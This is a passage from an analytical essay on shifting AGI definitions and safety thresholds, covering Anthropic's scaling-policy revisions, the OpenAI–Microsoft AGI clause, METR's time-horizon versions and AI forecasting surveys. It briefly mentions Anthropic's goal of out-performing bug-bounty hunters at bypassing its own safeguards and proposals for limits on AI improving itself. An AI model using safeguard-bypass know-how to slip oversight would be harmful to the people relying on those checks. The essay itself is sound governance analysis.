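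Anthropic changed its answer in November in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. Eight days earlier, it had warned in another amendment that it might imminently meet the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. That delay is a good argument for counting expected progress, because by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it has already been done. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the amendment which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR couldn't publish some of the relevant forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

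The answers of 9 and 10 November can both be right because one is about a single model and the other about the company's progress. A reader who took them for two ratings of the same thing would think AI had crossed the threshold overnight.

### The AGI clause

Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which gave Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed.

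OpenAI's public definition, set out in its charter, was outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones scores this definition "partial" on all five criteria, which include whether it provides a clear test and whether it stays stable over time. Among other things, the charter doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work has to be or how much supervision people may provide.

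The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An amount of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on the business as much as on the technology. A highly capable system might never earn that much if competitors soon matched it, and a weaker one might earn it if it had a billion subscribers.

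In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use. An independent panel is an improvement on a decision by OpenAI's own board, but without a published definition nobody else could predict or check its verdict.

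A further agreement in April 2026 removed most of the remaining incentive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technology's progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In September 2026, OpenAI's president told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI, but this didn't end the payments or the licence.

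### Moving the goalposts in both directions

Critics accuse AI companies of lowering the standard for AGI so that they can claim to have reached it. Aguilera Briones explains how this can happen without a change in the definition. If AGI means outperforming people at "most cognitive tasks", whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people, so the claim can be misleading even if the test scores are accurate.

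Critics of safety thresholds usually make the reverse accusation, that companies raise or remove a threshold when they are about to reach it. The timing of some changes supports this. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3 safeguards. It justified the change by arguing about how people would misuse a model, and cited no new finding in the changelog. Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first wrote the standard, so it looks more like the company fitted the requirement to the security it could achieve.

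In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines forced its teams to rush and left less time for improving the tests. That is a sensible reason, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. But the change also doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing while models were improving quickly.

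The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds with little evidence. Anthropic describes its original threshold for autonomous replication as an attempt to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. This is a good defence of changing a threshold, because a policy that never changed would commit a company to its guesses of 2023, some of which might turn out to be too lax.

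The reply is weaker as a defence of version 3.0. Better evidence about models can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but Anthropic's argument that it can't stop alone is about competitors. The company could have foreseen that problem in 2023 and to some extent did, since it expected that some later safeguards would be impossible without government help and hoped that governments would have agreed to act by then. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the change openly. It could have nominally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that was easy to satisfy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

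Anthropic also replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and it keeps the old wording of those goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves, for example, a February 2026 goal for the company to become better at bypassing its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The original target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can check whether the company quietly made a goal easier, although Anthropic still decides whether it has met its goals.

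### Telling refinement from evasion

One of Aguilera Briones's five criteria, which he calls procedural stability, makes a useful test for a revision. It has four conditions:

1. The author fixes the rule before knowing the results it will judge.
2. The author records every change.
3. People can still interpret results from earlier versions.
4. A change applies only to future results, not to results already known.

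Separately, he asks who wrote the rule, who benefits from it, who may revise it and who certifies the results, and whether outsiders can verify the verdict or appeal it. He doesn't turn these answers into a score.

The paper's evidence for the method is limited. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and he acknowledges that other people still need to apply the criteria and compare their scores with his. He also left company safety thresholds out of the scoring. He built the criteria for public verdicts on AGI, where a false positive is a serious error, whereas a company can reasonably set a safety threshold that gives some false alarms. Applying the four conditions to Anthropic's policy therefore goes beyond what he tested.

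A company could also meet all four conditions and still escape a duty. It could announce a weaker rule well in advance, record the change, keep the old documents and apply the new rule only to future models. So besides checking the conditions, it helps to work out which models the change would affect and whether the company benefits.

Here is how the four conditions apply to Anthropic's July 2026 change to the AI research threshold and to METR's January 2026 revision of the time horizon, which changed its tasks and testing software:

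| Condition | Anthropic, version 3.4 | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Partly | Partly |
| Changes recorded | Yes | Yes |
| Old results readable | Partly | Yes |
| Applied only forward | Doubtful | No, but the old results stand |

Anthropic's new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date its August assessment covered. Most of the progress being assessed had already happened by then, and Anthropic knew more about it than anyone else when it decided that AI's contribution shouldn't count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress was steady or slowing. This makes it doubtful that the change applied only to future results.

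Anthropic has kept good records. It published a marked-up copy of the changes and its reason for this change, and its *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment, has a section on the new threshold. Anyone can look up Opus 4.6's rating and the version of the policy behind it. But Anthropic's public history of the policy doesn't include a new estimate of that rating under the new wording, so readers have to work out how much of it carries over.

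Anthropic also controls most of the process. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The same two executives make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. METR's review is a useful check, particularly because METR disagreed with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic could redact confidential information and METR couldn't overrule the company.

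On balance, the July change looks more like refinement than evasion. It responded to a real ambiguity, and four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold under the revised wording. But the declaration imposed fewer obligations than it would have under version 2.2, which required adequate safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The current policy mainly commits Anthropic to plans for better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and further testing. It requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over every competitor. Anthropic may also pause whenever it chooses. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models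 so that safety and security could catch up. An audit of the threshold alone would therefore miss the February change to the duties, which matters more than the July change to the threshold.

METR's revision gets a similar result on the first condition, but for a different reason. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks and had already run some models on the new ones. The revision meets the second and third conditions because METR published the changes and kept the old results.

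METR fails the fourth condition, read literally, because it re-estimated earlier models. For a measurement, re-estimating is a strength. The condition makes more sense for duties and contracts, where applying a new rule to an old result could cancel an obligation someone had already incurred. Anyone applying the test to a measurement should instead ask whether the author has kept the old score.

METR wrote the scale, produces the scores and can revise both, so formally it is no more independent of its scale than Anthropic is of its own. But METR had no model to release and no duty to avoid, and a longer or shorter horizon for GPT-5 would not have saved it any money. Outsiders have also been able to reanalyse its results. These are good reasons to trust METR's motives more than a company's, but they don't show that it chose the right tasks.

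Outside control of safety thresholds would require someone other than the company to certify the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes something close to this. He wants laws that require audits and place independent evaluators inside AI companies, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legal speed limit would need a definition of speed, and the dispute over 1.97 shows how much could depend on who measures it.

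## Forecasting against milestones whose definitions change

A forecast date applies to only one definition of a milestone. Rewording the milestone can move the date by decades even if the forecasters' views of AI stay the same.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at everything (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part.

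The survey described the milestone in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 under the first description and by 2116 under the second.

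To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, which matched three years with three probabilities. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%, so the dates are not median answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence from 2059 to 2060.

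The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the second milestone shouldn't come later than the first. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away, about 77 years after high-level machine intelligence.

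Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made automating all occupations seem further off. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, or thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

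The explanation about physical work doesn't fit the answers very well. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers) and jobs in science (77) as among the last to be automated.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years at which that probability would reach certain levels. Although both groups had read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's.

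### The AGI forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody can score this prediction because the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich does score his predictions each year, though. He counted two of his previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

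Without a definition of AGI, people could call the forecast "AGI 2027" right or wrong on the same evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns.

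Other forecasts include some description of the milestone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", an AI agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His colleague Demis Hassabis uses a fuller standard, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity.

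The third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer monthly surveys and include AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition and results.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | an AI agent can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
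| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | within two to three years |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | a commercial AI system outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

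The LEAP dates are also conditional. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if the panel did agree, a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. By the same method, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

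A footnote to the results describes AGI differently, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation. Anyone quoting the medians should therefore include the definition from the main text.

Differences in wording could explain much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's. An AI system might do everything a typical person can and still perform worse than the top tenth of lawyers and engineers, cost too much, or fail in a single occupation.

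Wording explains much less of the gap between Hassabis and the panel. His standard seems at least as high as theirs, since few professionals could discover general relativity, yet he expects AGI by about 2029. If such a system then took five years to go on sale, become cheap enough and convince most of the panel, the date would be 2034, still 16 years before the experts' median of 2050. On this rough guess, wording accounts for about a quarter of the 21-year gap, and most of the rest is real disagreement about AI.

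Timing may also explain some of the difference. The panel answered before either man spoke, about six months earlier in Legg's case, and AI made striking progress in mathematics in between. Such news can move forecasts a long way. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The question format probably isn't responsible, at least for Legg. He gave a probability for a fixed year, while the institute asked its panel for years, and in the 2023 survey the fixed-year format produced later dates.

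Experts also disagree when they all answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts.

Forecasts of what a panel will agree on need careful reporting. In 2025 the institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. After a critic pointed this out, the institute reworded the result to match the question.

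### A success rate on changing tasks

The content of a measure can change even if nobody revises it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

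OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and agents are much better at some than at others. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even though the agents had not improved at either.

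Researchers might well change what they delegate as they learn what agents do well. But they might also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The published rates alone don't show which effect is larger.

OpenAI could separate these effects by weighting October's results for each kind of task by that kind's share of the work in March. It could also save a sample of the March tasks and give them to the October agents as bridging tasks.

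The task lengths are estimates of human effort, so they could drift too, but they would have to drift a long way to explain the whole increase. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). If neither the agents nor the kinds of task had changed, researchers would have to be giving estimates more than twice as long for the same work. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the doubling it explains.

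Success rates also depend on which outcomes are counted. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes. If 30 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 43%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. In the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

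An evaluator can avoid the changing mixture by giving everyone the same task. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's, because forecasting OpenAI's success rate partly means forecasting its researchers' habits. But METR's experiment covers only one task, so a forecast of its speed-up might not apply to any other kind of research.

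### Writing a question that survives a revision

Suppose that in January 2026 somebody had asked, "Will AI reach a 50% time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2026?" One way to answer is to start with GPT-5's horizon and extend METR's trend for models since 2023, but the result depends on which version of the scale is used. On TH1, the horizon starts at 138 minutes and doubles every 165 days, which gives about 20 hours at the end of the year, so the answer is no. On TH1.1, it starts at 214 minutes and doubles every 131 days, which gives about 53 hours, so the answer is yes.

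TH1.1 also can't measure a 40-hour horizon well, since METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours. If all 31 of the tasks that take people at least 8 hours took exactly 14, METR's curve for Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, would predict that the model passes about 15 of them. A curve with the same slope and a 40-hour horizon would predict about 20. Whether the forecast question resolves yes could therefore depend on about five tasks.

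On TH2, Kinniment and colleagues' November version with longer tasks, Faisal put GPT-6 Astra at about a week of human work. A working week is about 40 hours, so the answer under TH2 depends on the exact figure and perhaps on how METR rounds it. Someone forecasting in January couldn't have known which tasks would decide the question.

Even if the version is fixed, the original wording leaves several details unspecified. METR doesn't test every leading model, and its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. METR may also publish a result long after a model comes out, so "by the end of 2026" could refer to the model's release or to the result's publication. The question also doesn't specify whether METR's central estimate or the upper limit of its confidence interval counts. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit was more than five times the central estimate.

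A version number isn't precise enough to settle a forecast either. METR made a correction in March 2026 without changing the version number. A similar correction could reduce a horizon of 45 hours to 36 and change the answer to a forecasting question from yes to no.

A better question for January 2026 would have been:

> **Will a model that is public by 31 December 2026 have a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours?** The answer depends on METR's central estimate, using the tasks and method of Time Horizon 1.1 as they stand on 31 January 2026. Corrections of errors count, but results from new tasks do not. METR has until 31 March 2027 to publish. If it publishes no estimate for a leading model, or considers estimates of this size unreliable, the answer is yes if one model passes at least half of the tasks in METR's newest collection that METR expects to take people between 30 and 50 hours,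 provided there are at least ten. If that result is missing too, three judges will decide by majority, using any published evidence, whether a model could pass half of such tasks. The organiser will name the judges before forecasting opens, and they may not forecast on the question. If they find the evidence too weak, the organiser will list the question as unresolved.

Because of METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, this question would go to the fallback. It could then be resolved using the new tasks in TH2, without a dispute about whether TH2 is the same scale. The fallback doesn't require fitting a curve, so a model's failures on one-minute tasks couldn't affect the answer. The answer would still depend on METR's estimates of how long people need to complete the tasks.

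A question about much longer time horizons would need a fallback measure in another unit. Cotra doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful for tasks of several weeks. Several people can share most month-long software projects, unlike a one-hour debugging task. If AI agents can share them too, completing such a project may require little more ability than completing its parts. Her colleague Tom proposed measuring how long a large team of people would take. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that evaluators might be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether its horizon exceeds 200 hours.

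The rule for a missing answer matters most when a scale is close to saturation. In late 2025, an informal poll asked METR's staff how long the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026 if METR still reported something like its current measure. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. They thought the question had only about a 60% chance of having an answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

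In 100 such futures, the horizon would pass 32 hours in about 17, fall short in 43 and go unmeasured in 40. The unmeasured futures are probably not typical, since the measure is most likely to fail if AI improves very quickly. If the horizon passed 32 hours in 60% of the unmeasured futures, the overall chance would be about 41%. The staff's 29% could therefore be a good answer to the question they received but too low as a forecast of AI progress.

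Cotra's forecasts show a similar difference. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of about 40 hours or more. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it.

Some questions avoid METR's scale altogether. A question that the forecasting website Metaculus opened in 2020 asks when developers will announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

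- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
- With suitable robotic hardware, it follows written instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS with its first answer.

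Metaculus's administrators may accept a demonstration or credible statement from the developers, or the majority verdict of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. These rules deal well with who decides and what counts as evidence, and they name particular tests instead of a changing index.

However, a fixed test keeps its mistakes. Researchers who checked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the 75% that Metaculus requires in each subject, which would delay the question's resolution. The Metaculus date is also a poor comparison for LEAP's because Metaculus requires the system to assemble a model Ferrari, while LEAP excludes physical work.

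### Scoring forecasts after the scale has moved

Eighteen months of AI forecasts are now old enough to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. How far the scores depend on the version of a scale varies:

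| Forecast | Result | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | which problems count |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | which contest problems it includes |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 | METR's tasks and curve |
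| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | how the companies count revenue |
| AI researchers: a famous unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | who has to accept the proof |

The FrontierMath result was almost three times as high as the forecast, so no ordinary revision of the benchmark would make the forecast accurate. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro depend more on the version. Its makers keep adding problems from new programming contests, so a forecast about it should name the set of problems.

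The time-horizon score depends most on the version. The LEAP survey asked for a forecast of the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, 18 minutes below that forecast with more than seven months left in the year. In METR's study of its own method, reasonable choices of curve changed one model's 80% horizon by a factor of two, much more than the difference between the forecast and the May figure.

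Todd's general conclusion has support beyond METR's figures. Revenue, which is not a capability scale, also grew faster than superforecasters expected. But Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, they expected 60%. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after the year was over, which doubled the forecasters' error.

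Todd also explains one of his own mistakes, which anyone who extrapolates test scores could make. When scores are low and progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise next to 12% will forecast much too little progress.

Todd found that events company leaders predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's AGI forecast of two to three years by up to three times as well gives a range from 2028 to 2035, which is still well before the panel's medians. But Todd's finding comes from short forecasts of more specific events, so it may not hold for AGI.

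Even when a milestone is a fixed mathematics problem, people can disagree about when it has been met. Todd counts OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as the event that researchers had expected in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize only after a solution has been published and mathematicians have had at least two years to examine it. A forecasting question about when AI would solve the problem could therefore be closed already, but one about when AI would win the prize would have to stay open until at least 2028.
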